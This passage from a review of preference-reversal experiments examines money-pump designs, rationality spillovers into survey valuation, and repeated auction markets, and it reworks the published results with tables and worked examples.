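2. If he had put the higher price on the bet he preferred, nothing happened, and he went on to the next pair.
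3. If he had put it on the other bet, the experimenter took him through one round of the money pump, for real money.
4. The experimenter then showed him the same pair again, and he started over from step 1.

A subject might prefer the P-bet but price it at $4 and the $-bet at $6. One round of the pump costs him $2, and the experimenter then offers him the same two bets again. If he now prices the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet still at $4, he loses another dollar. If he prices the $-bet at $3.90, or says he prefers it after all, the experimenter lets him move on.

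As in 1985, subjects had to make any trade that matched their answers, and they knew this from the start. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, accurately write that the experimenters "compelled" inconsistent subjects to make the losing trades. In effect, an inconsistent subject paid a fine equal to the gap between his two prices, within minutes of giving the answers that caused it. Loomes and colleagues find it understandable that this would sober him.

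### What the experimenters simplified

Braga says that Chu and Chu "purified" the 1985 design. They dropped the random-price selling procedure and did not have subjects play the bets, leaving only the money pump.

Asking for a "fair" price, rather than a buying or selling price, also meant that no subject had to buy a bet at a sum he had named as his lowest selling price. This doesn't remove the gap between what a subject would pay for a bet and what he would accept for it, but he knows he may have to trade in either direction, so the experimenter is not misleading him.

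The simpler design also rules out some technical explanations for reversals. One is the problem that Karni and Safra found in the selling procedure. Another, which Charles Holt proposed in 1986 and Braga reviews, concerns experiments that draw one task at random and carry out only that one. A subject who knows about the draw is choosing a single large gamble made up of all his answers. If he violates the independence axiom, his best answer to one question may depend on his answers to the others, so he can seem to reverse even when his ranking of the two bets is stable. Chu and Chu used no random offers and no draw, so neither argument applies, and reversing could only lose a subject money, whatever he thought of the bets.

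Simplification alone did not get rid of reversals. On the first pair, 29 of the 83 subjects (35%) reversed, a rate similar to the 32% and 40% in the first runs of the 1985 experiment, before anyone had lost money. Reversing was a mistake under the rules of the game, so these 29 people had probably not worked out what the experimenter would do with their answers, even though they knew that he could hold them to any trade.

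Chu and Chu concluded that reversals diminish in a simplified, marketlike environment where arbitrage exploits them. The arbitrage was the marketlike part of the setting. Braga mentions no other traders, auction or market price, only an experimenter who profits from inconsistent answers as a professional arbitrageur would from inconsistent prices. Braga accepts that the pump worked but denies that the result is evidence about markets.

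### How many losses it took

The 29 subjects who reversed on the first pair went through an average of 1.7 rounds of the pump before their answers agreed. They went through about 49 rounds in all, and about 20 of these were repeats by people who had just lost money on the same two bets. At least a quarter of the 29 must have needed only one round, since otherwise the average would be higher.

Braga says that subjects learned quickly, as do Loomes and colleagues, and none of them is surprised. But the average is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the experimenter stopped only when the answers agreed. Reversals on a pair therefore had to reach zero eventually, even if nobody learned.

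A subject who forgot each loss and answered afresh every time, reversing his preference with probability q, would go through 1/(1 − q) rounds on average once he had reversed. That is 1.5 rounds if q is 35%, the rate at which the whole group reversed at first, and 1.7 if q is 41%. So people who learned nothing from their losses could have stopped losing money about as fast as the real subjects did.

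However, many people who reverse are not careless in this way. Most subjects in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment reversed every time they had chosen the P-bet. Someone who would normally reverse nine times out of ten would take ten rounds, on average, to stop by chance. If most of the 29 were like that, an average of 1.7 means they changed their behavior almost at once. We can't distinguish these two kinds of subject from the average alone, but the results for the next pairs help somewhat.

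### Whether the lesson carried over to new pairs

After settling the first pair, each subject saw two more. Braga reports who reversed on each and whether they had reversed before, so readers can separate subjects who had already lost money from those who had not. The counts cover each subject's first answers to a pair.

| Subjects who reversed | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
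| All subjects | 29 of 83 (35%) | 16 of 83 (19%) | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Those who had already lost money | (nobody yet) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Those who had not | 29 of 83 (35%) | 11 of 54 (20%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |

None of the 29 subjects who lost money on the first pair reversed on the third. Only one of the 40 subjects did, and that subject had first lost money on the second pair. Chu and Chu concluded that the learning effect is lasting, although they tested it over only two more pairs of bets.

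The setting was equally simple for all three pairs, so simplicity can't explain why the overall rate fell from 35% to 8%. The losses are the obvious explanation, but they may not account for the whole drop, because reversals also became rarer among people who had lost nothing, from 35% to 20% to 14% (bottom row). Much of the decline in this group is probably due to sorting, because everyone who reversed on a pair left the group, and those who remained were the least inclined to reverse. Practice may have helped too, and the later pairs may have been less likely to prompt reversals.

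On the second pair, subjects who had lost money reversed almost as often as subjects who had not (17% against 20%). This suggests that the losses did reduce reversals, because the 29 subjects who had lost money had all just reversed, while the other 54 had all just avoided it. Without any learning, the 29 should have reversed considerably more often than the others. Even at the group's original rate of 35%, ten of them would have reversed on the second pair, but only five did.

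The contrast is clearer on the third pair, where one of the 40 subjects who had lost money reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had not lost any. If losses made no difference and everyone was equally prone to reverse, a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in fifteen. That would be rather weak evidence if the two groups had started out alike. It is stronger because the 40 had already shown themselves more prone to reverse, and most of them had very likely learned something.

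The experiment needed a group that saw the same three pairs without anyone trading against them. The 1985 study had such a group, and its subjects reversed 11% less often the second time. Braga mentions no such group in Chu and Chu's experiment, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 35% to 8% would have happened without the trading.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Writers on preference reversal have cited the 1985 study as evidence that reversals persist, while Braga says that Chu and Chu made them "disappear altogether". The two studies' designs differ in several ways that might explain the different results.

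| | Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) | Chu and Chu |
|---|---|---|
| Could subjects refuse the trades? | No | No |
| When the trades came | After all eighteen tasks | Straight after each pair |
| Rounds of the pump | One for each reversal | As many as it took |
| When the same pair came back | In the second run | Immediately |
| Pairs of bets | Six | Three |
| Price requested | Lowest selling price in half the treatments | "Fair" price |
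| What happened besides the pump | One task, drawn at random, carried out for money | Nothing |
| Group without trades | Yes | None reported |

Braga attributes the quick learning to the purity of the pump but does not examine which feature mattered most, so the reasons below are inferences from the designs.

The most important difference is probably that Chu and Chu kept each subject on a pair until his answers agreed, which guaranteed that reversals on that pair would disappear. Had they stopped after a single loss, as in 1985, their result would have looked much less complete. If the chance of reversing again was the same after every loss, an average of 1.7 rounds implies that about 12 of the 29 reversed again the next time they saw the pair. An author could easily have reported that as evidence that reversals persist even under exploitation.

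Compared at the same stage, the two studies' results are also closer than their reputations suggest. After one batch of losses, the 1985 subjects still reversed on 27% of pairs. After finishing with the first pair, Chu and Chu's subjects reversed 19% of the time on the next one. Their large improvement came on the third pair, where the rate fell to 8%. The 1985 study has no comparable figure because it ended after the second run.

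Timing probably mattered too. To learn anything specific, a subject in 1985 had to connect each loss with a choice and two prices he had given some time before. Chu and Chu's subject had just lost money because of one of the only three answers he had given since the last pair.

Even a subject who fully understood the pump would have found it harder to protect himself in the 1985 experiment. He had to put the higher price on whichever bet he chose, but he chose and priced the bets in separate tasks, so he needed to remember his choice from a pair when one of its bets turned up alone. In Chu and Chu's experiment he chose between the two bets and priced them together. A subject could have learned the same lesson in both experiments and still reversed now and then in the older one because he forgot his choices. The main effect of Chu and Chu's simplification may have been to make the lesson easy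 to apply once subjects had learned it from their losses.

Both studies forced the trades on their subjects, so compulsion can't explain why their results differed. Easier bets probably explain little too. Chu and Chu's subjects began by reversing about as often as the 1985 subjects had, which suggests that at least the first pair of bets was no easier. Braga does not describe Chu and Chu's bets, though, so later pairs may have been easier than the 1985 pairs, in which the two bets had nearly equal average payoffs.

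### An answer that stops the loss

A subject loses money to the pump only when his answers disagree with each other. The amount he loses does not depend on what either bet is really worth to him.

So a subject who claims to prefer the P-bet is as safe with prices of $4 and $3.99 as with $4 and $1. He would even be safe with $400 and $1, as long as the experimenter traded only against reversals, though he might not dare to name $400 at first because he knew he could have to pay it. He can also protect himself by claiming to prefer a bet he dislikes, which does him no harm since he will not have to play it. The random draw in the 1985 experiment gave subjects at least a small reason to choose the bet they wanted and price it truthfully. Braga objects that subjects had no chance of playing the bets, so their preferences between them were irrelevant.

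The student whom Lichtenstein interviewed refused to lower his price for Bet A from 550 points to 399. In Chu and Chu's experiment, that would have cost him 150 points' worth of real money every time the pair came back, and he would presumably have given in after a round or two. The experimenters would then have recorded that he had learned to be consistent, though his opinion of both bets might not have changed.

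The results on new pairs rule out the simplest version of this worry, that subjects had merely found a safe answer for the first pair. The second pair had different bets, so they could not reuse that answer. They needed a general rule, and the simplest is to name a higher price for whichever bet they say they prefer. Only one of the 40 subjects who had lost money on an earlier pair broke this rule on the third. But a subject can follow the rule without knowing what the bets are worth to him, just as he could answer 399 without knowing.

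A subject who stopped reversing may have learned more than how to avoid losing money. Most of those who reversed in Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's experiment had overpriced the $-bet. If he had too, losing money could have made him look at the bet again, notice how often it loses, and lower his price because he now thought it was worth less. His answers would look the same as those of someone who was only trying to avoid further losses from the money pump.

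One more question at the end would have helped tell these two people apart. Suppose a subject who once priced the $-bet at $6 has lowered his price to $3.90. The experimenter could offer him a choice between $4 for certain and playing the bet for real. If he has changed his mind about the bet, he will take the $4. If he lowered the price only to escape the pump, he may well turn down the money and play.

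## Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003): whether the lesson carried over to other decisions

Chu and Chu's subjects reversed less often on new pairs of bets after losing money on an earlier pair. But the experimenters were still ready to trade against them, so the subjects had good reason to stay careful. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, asked whether people would also become more consistent in decisions where nobody could take their money.

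The question came from environmental economics. Governments often want to know how much people value things that nobody sells, such as clean air or a healthy bear population, so economists survey people about what they would pay. If people say they would pay more for one program but vote for another, the government has two conflicting rankings and no obvious way to choose between them. Cherry and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Irwin, Slovic, Lichtenstein and McClelland that had already linked preference reversals to the measurement of environmental values.

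In a market, a trader can profit from someone whose choices are inconsistent, and the losses may teach that person to stop. Nobody can profit this way from a survey answer. Ehmke and Shogren (2008), in *Experimental methods for environment and development economics*, argue that people become more rational when others reward their rational choices and punish their irrational ones, and that many environmental questions aren't subject to this pressure. If consistency learned in one task spread to others, a researcher could train people on gambles before surveying them about environmental goods such as bears.

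### Two tasks and one pump

Each subject did two sets of preference-reversal tasks. In one set, the experimenters ran a money pump on subjects who reversed, and in the other they did not trade against them. Cherry and colleagues call it a rationality spillover when the money pump in the first set makes answers in the second more consistent. This account relies on the paper's abstract and a short summary by Loomes and colleagues.

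The tasks without a pump used gambles for real money, hypothetical gambles for money, or hypothetical gambles over environmental experiences. A pair of environmental gambles might consist of a high chance of seeing a common animal, such as an elk, and a low chance of seeing a grizzly bear.

The hypothetical tasks are the harder test of whether the lesson carried over. When the gambles paid real money, a wary subject might have made his answers agree in case the experimenters decided to trade on those too, but in a hypothetical task he had no money at stake. He also couldn't rely on arithmetic for the environmental gambles. Someone who loses money on the classic $-bet can work out that it pays $3.85 on average and name a price near that, but an 11-in-36 chance of seeing a grizzly has no average payoff in dollars. To answer more consistently there, he needed a more general lesson than the right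 value of one bet.

Cherry and colleagues found that the spillover extended to both the hypothetical choices and the environmental gambles. Its size is harder to judge because neither the abstract nor the summary by Loomes and colleagues gives reversal rates. The size matters because practice alone made the 1985 subjects somewhat more consistent.

The subjects also did both tasks in the same experiment. A subject who has just lost money by putting the higher price on the bet he turned down may find it easier to avoid doing so in both tasks than to behave differently in each. Someone filling in a survey at home has not just lost money to the researcher. Ehmke and Shogren themselves caution against applying context-dependent findings outside the setting that produced them. The 2003 result therefore gives little reason to expect that ordinary market experience makes people's survey answers consistent.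 It gives more reason to think that a researcher could make them more consistent by including the training in the survey.

### Subjects changed their prices and kept their choices

According to the abstract, subjects stopped reversing by lowering their stated values for the high-risk gambles (the $-bets), and their preference ordering did not change. Loomes and colleagues also describe lower prices for the $-bet as the main effect of the learning.

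Subjects could have stopped losing money more easily by changing their choices than by lowering their prices for the $-bet. Suppose a subject chooses the P-bet but prices it at $3.50 and the $-bet at $5.50, so that each round of the pump costs him $2. He can end the losses by saying that he prefers the $-bet. If he lowers its price instead, he has to find a figure at or below $3.50, and if he stops at $4.50 he still loses $1 a round.

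Raising the price of the P-bet would not have been enough, since its top prize of $4 is less than $5.50. Loomes and colleagues argue more generally that only a narrow range of prices seems reasonable for the P-bet, because it is very likely to pay its modest prize, while the larger prize of the $-bet leaves room for a much wider range. A subject with only a vague idea of what the $-bet is worth can therefore lower its price by $2 without feeling that he has said something false.

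The trades may also have drawn his attention to that price. He pays $5.50 for the $-bet, swaps it at no charge, and gets $3.50 back, so he would naturally conclude that he paid too much for the $-bet. The student in Lichtenstein's interview also traced his loss to that price but didn't change it. The 2003 subjects had real money at stake, so they presumably had a stronger reason to lower theirs.

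The abstract also describes the stated prices as values "to buy and sell" the gambles. If subjects had to buy or sell at the same price, as with Chu and Chu's "fair" price, they may have lowered it for fear of having to buy a long shot, as Braga suspected of some subjects in 1985. Their prices could then fall even if their opinion of the bet stayed the same.

With environmental gambles, subjects had more freedom to raise the price of the safer option. A near-certain sight of an elk has no top prize in dollars, so a subject could have made his prices agree with his choices by offering more for the elk. Cherry and colleagues report lower prices for the high-risk gambles and make no exception for the environmental ones. If subjects also cut the price of the grizzly gamble, they may have carried over a habit of marking down the long shot, along with the more general lesson that prices should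 agree with choices.

### Explaining the pump without taking any money

Neither the 1985 study nor Chu and Chu's could separate the effect of losing money from the effect of seeing how one's answers could be exploited. Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, came closer. In one version of their experiment, which Loomes and colleagues also summarise, subjects learned about money pumps from hypothetical examples, which economists call "cheap talk", and lost no money. The effects found in 2003 still occurred.

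Nobody had exploited these subjects, so the result is notable for anyone who thinks that exploitation makes people consistent. It also agrees with Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews, in which talk alone changed most students' answers. Cherry and Shogren, however, taught with examples, which a researcher could print in a questionnaire.

Real losses may still have a stronger effect than an explanation, since Loomes and colleagues don't say whether the examples worked as well as real trades. Without losses, it is also harder to know why subjects changed their answers. Like Lichtenstein's students, they may just have been giving the answers the experimenter seemed to want.

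Another way to teach subjects without making them lose money is to let them watch the bets being played. Kim and Hoffman did this in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, before subjects made any decisions. Afterward, subjects who chose the P-bet named a higher selling price for it, on average, than for the $-bet, so their average prices agreed with their choices. They also made fewer standard reversals, though these were still more common than non-standard ones.

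The average prices agreed with the choices even though standard reversals stayed more common. This is possible because a few large price gaps in favor of the P-bet can outweigh many small gaps in favor of the $-bet. Suppose ten subjects choose the P-bet and price it at $3.50. If six of them price the $-bet at $4 and four price it at $1.50, its average price is $3, which is below that of the P-bet, even though six of the ten have reversed.

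Kim and Hoffman's subjects also reversed less often after learning how the bets turn out, without needing to be told that a trader could exploit inconsistent answers. This suggests that some people overprice the $-bet because they don't have a clear idea of how often it loses. Cherry and Shogren's examples gave subjects a reason to make their answers agree, but may not have given them information that would help them decide what the $-bet was worth to them.

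### Lower prices for long shots in general

Cherry and Shogren also found that after real or hypothetical money-pumping, subjects tended to put lower values on low-probability gambles outside the preference-reversal task. Feeling poorer can't explain this, since it also happened to subjects who had lost nothing.

The side effect helps to show what subjects had learned. A subject can protect himself from the pump either by giving the higher price to whichever bet he chooses or by putting lower prices on long shots. Both rules work in the common case, where he chooses the P-bet and overprices the $-bet, but they lead to different answers in other cases.

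| Situation | Give the higher price to the bet you choose | Put lower prices on long shots |
|---|---|---|
| He chooses the P-bet | He prices the $-bet below the P-bet | He lowers the price of the $-bet, and his answers agree if he lowers it enough |
| He chooses the $-bet | He keeps the price of the $-bet above that of the P-bet | He lowers the price of the $-bet and may create a non-standard reversal |
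| He prices one long shot on its own | The rule doesn't apply | He names a lower price |

The first rule, giving the higher price to the chosen bet, doesn't apply to a gamble offered alone, because there is no choice for the price to match. Cherry and Shogren's subjects still lowered their prices for such gambles, so they had learned something closer to the second rule, perhaps in addition to the first. They may not have put it into words, and some may just have become warier of gambles that usually lose.

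The middle row suggests that an experimenter could also learn something by counting standard and non-standard reversals separately. If subjects were mainly learning to lower their prices for long shots, those who chose the $-bet should have begun to make more non-standard reversals, at least until they lost money to the pump by doing so. If they were learning to match prices to choices, both kinds of reversal should have become rarer.

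Whether the lower prices are better depends on the price each subject set before the training. Under the random-price selling procedure, a price that is d dollars too high or too low again leads to an expected loss of about d²/20 dollars. Suppose a long shot is worth $3 to each of two people, and both lower their prices by $2 or more after the training.

| | Price before | Expected loss before | Price after | Expected loss after |
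|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | $5.00 | 20 cents | $2.00 | 5 cents |
| Second person | $3.50 | 1.25 cents | $1.50 | 11.25 cents |

The first person had badly overpriced the gamble, so the training helped him even though he overcorrected. The second was nearly right before the training and did worse after it. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that most reversals come from overpriced $-bets, which suggests that people like the first person are common among those who reverse. But Cherry and Shogren's hypothetical examples could have reached people who had never reversed, some of whom may not have overpriced the gamble.

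This matters for surveys because many environmental policies concern unlikely events. Ehmke and Shogren list overestimating unlikely but severe events among the anomalies that undermine the case for basing policy on people's choices. Training people to put less weight on small chances might reduce that error, but it could also lower the value they report for a small chance of seeing a grizzly. A survey researcher then couldn't tell whether the training had corrected a mistake or taught people to undervalue something they care about. The training also might not reduce what people would pay to avoid a rare disaster, since the pump uses gambles that people hope to win.

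Loomes and colleagues doubt that money-pump experiments explain much about everyday behavior, but they accept that these findings could matter for survey design. The side effect is a reason to be careful, because training that might make prices and choices agree would also change the prices the researcher set out to measure.

### Arbitrage inside a survey

In *Preference reversals* (2014), the economist Christopher McIntosh proposed using arbitrage within double-bounded dichotomous choice, a common survey method that asks each person two yes-or-no questions about price. A researcher might first ask whether someone would pay $20 a year for a program to protect grizzlies. If he says yes, the researcher asks about $40. If he says no, the researcher asks about $10. His answers place the program's value to him in one of four ranges: at least $40, from $20 to $40, from $10 to $20, or below $10.

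A single question would show only whether the value was above or below $20. The second question narrows the range, so the researcher learns more from each respondent. Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen analysed this advantage in 1991. Respondents also don't have to think of a price themselves, which could matter for preference reversals because people often reverse by naming a very high price for the $-bet.

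One way to add arbitrage would be to ask the two questions about each of two programs, and then ask which program the respondent prefers. Suppose he would pay $40 for the grizzly program but would not pay $20 for an elk program, and then chooses the elk program. He has reversed, and the researcher can show him what a trader could do:

1. The trader sells him the grizzly program for $40, which he said he would pay.
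2. The trader swaps it for the elk program, which he said he prefers.
3. The trader buys the elk program back for $20, a sum he said he would not pay for it.

He is $20 poorer, and the researcher can ask whether he would like to change any of his answers.

This version would miss small reversals. If his answers place both programs between $20 and $40, the researcher can't tell which one he values more, so there is no contradiction to point out. This may not matter much, since small reversals cost little and are more likely to be slips.

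The last step is a bigger problem because of the gap between buying and selling prices. The respondent said only that he would not pay $20 for the elk program, so he could reasonably refuse to sell it for that. A researcher could avoid this by asking for selling prices as well, but that would make the survey longer and less simple.

The trades would also have to be hypothetical, because a researcher has no grizzly program to sell. Cherry and Shogren's results suggest that an explanation might be enough to change people's answers, and that it might also lower their prices for unlikely outcomes in general. A good test would therefore give the explanation to a random half of the respondents, then compare both the number of reversals in each half and the prices each half put on something the explanation didn't cover.

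Nobody seems to have run such a test. As of March 2025, the research index EconPapers listed no papers citing McIntosh's, although it can miss some.

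## Repeated markets in which no one is money-pumped

Chu and Chu's subjects reversed less often on each new pair of bets, but the study had no group that saw the same pairs without losing money. Other economists' experiments offer a partial comparison. Their subjects repeatedly priced the same bets in an auction and learned the market price after each round, but nobody traded against them when they contradicted themselves. If these subjects became consistent anyway, the money pump would explain less of the improvement in Chu and Chu's study.

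### Early markets for the bets

In 1987, Marc Knez and Vernon Smith let subjects trade the bets with one another and still observed reversals. Loomes and colleagues cite the results of this experiment as evidence that people reverse less often when they name buying prices than when they name selling prices.

In *Individual valuation, market valuation, and the preference reversal phenomenon*, MacDonald and Huth (1989) replaced the random-price selling procedure with a repeated second-price auction. In a second-price selling auction, each subject owns a bet and submits a sealed asking price. Whoever names the lowest price sells the bet and receives the second-lowest price. As in the random-price procedure, a subject does best to name what the bet is worth to him.

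In the first round, MacDonald and Huth's subjects reversed much as Grether and Plott's had. By the last round, the two prices in a reversal were significantly closer together in dollars. Practice in pricing may explain this without any effect from the market, since the 1985 subjects who faced no arbitrage improved in the same way.

### Five rounds of auctions against five rounds of individual pricing

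In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1993, final version published in 1996), Cox and Grether set out to explain why people look irrational in experiments on individual choice but fairly rational in experiments on markets. The design details and reversal rates given here come from Braga's review.

Subjects priced each bet five times in a row, using one of three methods:

- In the second-price auction, groups of five submitted sealed prices. The experimenter bought the bet from whoever asked least, at the second-lowest price, and the other four played it.
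- In the English clock auction, the price started at the bet's top prize and fell by five cents a second. Subjects dropped out when they no longer wanted to sell. The last one left sold the bet at the price where the previous subject had dropped out, and the others played it.
- In individual pricing, each subject used the random-price selling procedure without any competitors.

Subjects priced both bets in a pair, then chose between them once. They saw the results of their decisions and their accumulated earnings as they went along. Some received all or half of what they won, while others got a fixed payment whatever they did.

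Braga reports reversals as percentages of the times each bet was chosen. The table shows these as numbers of reversals because some of the groups were very small.

| Method and pay | Choices | Standard / non-standard, round 1 | Standard / non-standard, round 5 | Share of choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, real money | 60 | 27 / 2 | 10 / 8 | 48%, then 30% |
| Second-price auction, fixed pay | 20 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 40%, then 30% |
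| Clock auction, real money | 40 | 18 / 8 | 9 / 7 | 65%, then 40% |
| Clock auction, fixed pay | 20 | 13 / 1 | 10 / 1 | 70%, then 55% |
| Individual pricing, real money | 60, then 20 | 24 / 3 | 4 / 0 | 45%, then 20% |

(The three standard reversals in round 5 of the fixed-pay second-price auction are a guess. Braga prints a rate of 21.3%, which is impossible with eleven choices of the P-bet, and 27.3% is the likeliest correction.)

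In the second-price auction with real money, subjects began with 27 standard reversals and only 2 non-standard ones. By the fifth round, the two kinds were about equally common. Cox and Grether conclude that subjects' bids were by then generally consistent with their choices.

The asymmetry had disappeared, but 18 of the 60 choices still disagreed with the prices. Standard reversals fell by 17, while non-standard reversals rose by 6. If subjects had only been learning what the bets were worth to them, both kinds should have become rarer. The rise is small enough to be chance, but it would also be expected if something was lowering everyone's price for the $-bet, including the prices of people who preferred it.

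Individual pricing produced a different result in the fifth round, where all four remaining reversals were standard and the usual asymmetry survived. However, only 20 choices remained, and if the two kinds of reversal had been equally likely, all four would have been standard about one time in sixteen. Subjects who priced the bets alone also ended with a lower total reversal rate than those in the auction (20% against 30%), so someone running a money pump would have found more targets in the auction.

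Incentives made less difference than the type of auction. Cox and Grether report the usual pattern in the first round of the second-price auction both with and without incentives. Braga's figures, however, show four reversals of each kind in the fixed-pay group, though that group made only twenty choices, too few to conclude much.

In the clock auction with fixed pay, subjects made standard reversals throughout. Cox and Grether suspect they got bored. The price of the classic $-bet started at $16 and took four minutes to fall to $4, the starting price of the P-bet. A subject whose pay did not depend on the outcome had little reason to wait, and dropping out early made it look as if he valued the $-bet highly.

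### Prices that drift toward the market price

Cox and Grether found that subjects tended to ask for more in the next round after seeing a higher market price, and for less after seeing a lower one. Researchers call this price-following "shaping." The last market price doesn't indicate how much a subject would enjoy playing a bet, but someone unsure what the bet is worth to him may still use it as a clue.

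This tendency matters under the second-price rule because the market price in a group of five is the second-lowest price, well below what most sellers asked. People's prices vary much more for the $-bet than for the P-bet, so many sellers of the $-bet ask far more than the market price and can lower their prices a lot, while most sellers of the P-bet already ask close to it.

Suppose five sellers, A to E, each move their price halfway toward the last market price after every round, while their opinions of the two bets and their choices stay the same.

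| Seller | Bet he chooses | $-bet price, round 1 | $-bet price, round 5 | P-bet price, round 1 | P-bet price, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P-bet | $2.50 | $2.97 | $3.30 | $3.49 |
| B | P-bet | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| C | P-bet | $5.00 | $3.13 | $3.60 | $3.51 |
| D | P-bet | $6.00 | $3.19 | $3.80 | $3.52 |
| E | $-bet | $8.00 | $3.31 | $4.00 | $3.53 |

The market price is $3 for the $-bet and $3.50 for the P-bet in every round, because B always asks the second-lowest price. In the first round, C and D make standard reversals. By the fifth, all five sellers put the higher price on the P-bet, so C's and D's prices agree with their choices. E, who was consistent at the start, now makes a non-standard reversal. The number of reversals has halved and the usual asymmetry is gone, even though no one has learned anything about the bets.

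If the rule used the second-highest price instead, the same sellers would move the other way. The market price would be $6 for the $-bet and $3.80 for the P-bet, and by the fifth round all five would price the $-bet higher. A and B would start to reverse, C and D would keep reversing, and E would stay consistent. An experimenter could make reversals seem to become rarer or more common by changing which seller's price sets the market price.

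Loomes and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler that found this kind of effect with coffee mugs. In repeated second-price auctions with ten people, buyers offered more over time and sellers asked for less. The reverse happened when the ninth price counted. List and Shogren, who auctioned sandwiches with varying risks of contamination, found a significant but small effect of past prices, and none when they gave subjects fuller information about the sandwiches.

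Braga offers another explanation of Cox and Grether's results, which is that the auctions gave subjects more chances to play the $-bet and see it lose. Four of the five sellers in each auction played the bet. A subject who priced it alone at $5 would play it only about half the time, and would have to ask for $8 to play it as often as the sellers in the auctions did. Regressions by Cox and Grether support this explanation, since the possible loss in a bet had no effect on subjects' first price for it but did affect the later ones.

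### Which mistakes cost money in an auction

Loomes and colleagues propose the market discipline hypothesis to explain how markets could make people consistent. It assumes that everyone has a consistent underlying value for each bet but may misstate it. As the market repeats, people correct the mistakes that cost them money in earlier rounds, but they have no particular reason to correct the others.

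In an auction where five people offer to sell the $-bet and the middle asking price becomes the market price, the two who asked for less sell at that price and the other three keep the bet.

| Seller | What the bet is worth to him | Price he asks | What happens at the market price of $3 | Cost of his mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | $2.50 | $1.50 | Sells, as he should | Nothing |
| W | $4.00 | $2.00 | Sells a bet worth $4 for $3 | $1 |
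| X | $3.00 | $3.00 | Keeps the bet and sets the price | No mistake |
| Y | $2.00 | $5.00 | Keeps a bet worth $2 when he could have had $3 | $1 |
| Z | $3.40 | $8.00 | Keeps the bet, as he should | Nothing |

According to the hypothesis, W will raise his price and Y will lower his. Suppose they ask for $3.50 and $2.50 in the next round. The market price is still $3, but now V and Y sell. Everyone does what is best for him at that price, so nobody has a reason to change again.

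Z has made the biggest mistake, overpricing the bet by $4.60, but it has not lost him any money. He could keep asking for $8 as long as the market price stays below $3.40. Suppose the P-bet is worth $3.70 to him, and he prices it correctly and chooses it. He then reverses by $4.30 in every round without losing money, whereas a money pump would take $4.30 from him in one round.

A money pump depends on how a person's prices compare with each other, while the result of an auction depends on how each price compares with other people's prices. A subject can therefore be very inconsistent in an auction and still gain from every trade.

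The hypothesis therefore predicts that reversals among individuals should become rarer but not disappear, because some people may go on misstating their values indefinitely. The market price, however, should settle near the true value of the person in the middle. In the example, the price and the middle of the five true values are both $3. If markets correct mistakes in this way, inconsistencies in market prices should eventually disappear.

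### Six rounds at the middle price

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden tested both predictions in an experiment that they first reported in 2007 and published in 2010. They recruited 175 students at the University of East Anglia and randomly divided them into 33 groups of five or seven. Each group traded two bets:

- P-bet: an 81% chance of winning £4, with an average payoff of £3.24.
- $-bet: a 19% chance of winning £18, with an average payoff of £3.42.

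Subjects could not lose money on either bet. The experimenters chose 19% and 81% rather than 20% and 80% so that subjects would be less tempted to calculate the averages.

Each group took part in a buying auction and a selling auction for each bet, mixed in random order with auctions for other gambles. Every auction ran for six rounds. Buyers received £9, and sellers received the bet. After practising, subjects answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would pay £6 (for buyers) or accept £3 (for sellers), and the computer worked out their price from the answers. The questions were the same for both bets, and as similar as possible for buying and selling, so the wording could not easily have caused the differences the experimenters were looking for.

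They controlled for price-following in two ways. First, they used the middle price people named as the market price, so it was not biased toward the top or bottom. Second, they examined market prices as well as individual ones. If everyone moves part of the way toward the market price, the person in the middle stays there and the market price does not change, so any change in it must come from something else.

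After each round, the experimenters told subjects the market price and whether they had traded. They did not play out any bets until the end, when they drew one round or the final choice at random and carried it out for real, so watching the $-bet lose could not have led subjects to lower their price for it.

The choice between the two bets came last. The figures below compare it with prices in the first and sixth rounds.

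| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average selling price minus buying price, $-bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average selling price minus buying price, P-bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| The same gap in market prices, $-bet | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| The same gap in market prices, P-bet | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| Standard / non-standard reversals, selling prices | 49 / 10 | 42 / 19 |
| Standard / non-standard reversals, buying prices | 39 / 10 | 41 / 12 |

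The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, as the hypothesis predicts. In the sixth round, individuals still asked for significantly more than they would pay, but the gap between market prices was no longer significant. For the $-bet, most of the change came from sellers, who lowered their average price from £5.39 to £4.14. Price-following cannot explain this, because the market price fell too.

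Preference reversals did not become rarer. With selling prices, 34% of the 175 subjects reversed in the first round and 35% in the sixth. With buying prices, the figures were 28% and 30%. Standard reversals became somewhat less common with selling prices, while non-standard ones nearly doubled but remained less than half as common as standard ones. Non-standard reversals had also become more common in Cox and Grether's auctions.

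Loomes and colleagues also looked for reversals in whole groups, where the $-bet has the higher market price but most members choose the P-bet, or the opposite. These reversals shouldn't occur if people are consistent and differ only in how much they dislike risk. In a line from the boldest member to the most cautious, the person in the middle sets the price of both bets. He also chooses the same bet as the majority, since everyone on one side of him shares his preference.

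With selling prices, 10 of the 33 groups reversed in the first round, all in the standard direction, and 5 reversed in the sixth, 3 of them in the standard direction. This is the experiment's best evidence that trading reduces reversals. But with buying prices the number of groups that reversed rose from 6 to 10, and Loomes and colleagues consider the counts too small for useful statistical tests.

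They therefore also examined individuals who had named prices within 50p of the market price for both bets. The hypothesis implies that these people's prices should be the most reliable after six rounds. Of the 58 sellers who met this criterion in the sixth round, 17 (29%) made standard reversals and 5 made non-standard ones. The rate of standard reversals among all subjects was slightly lower, at 24%.

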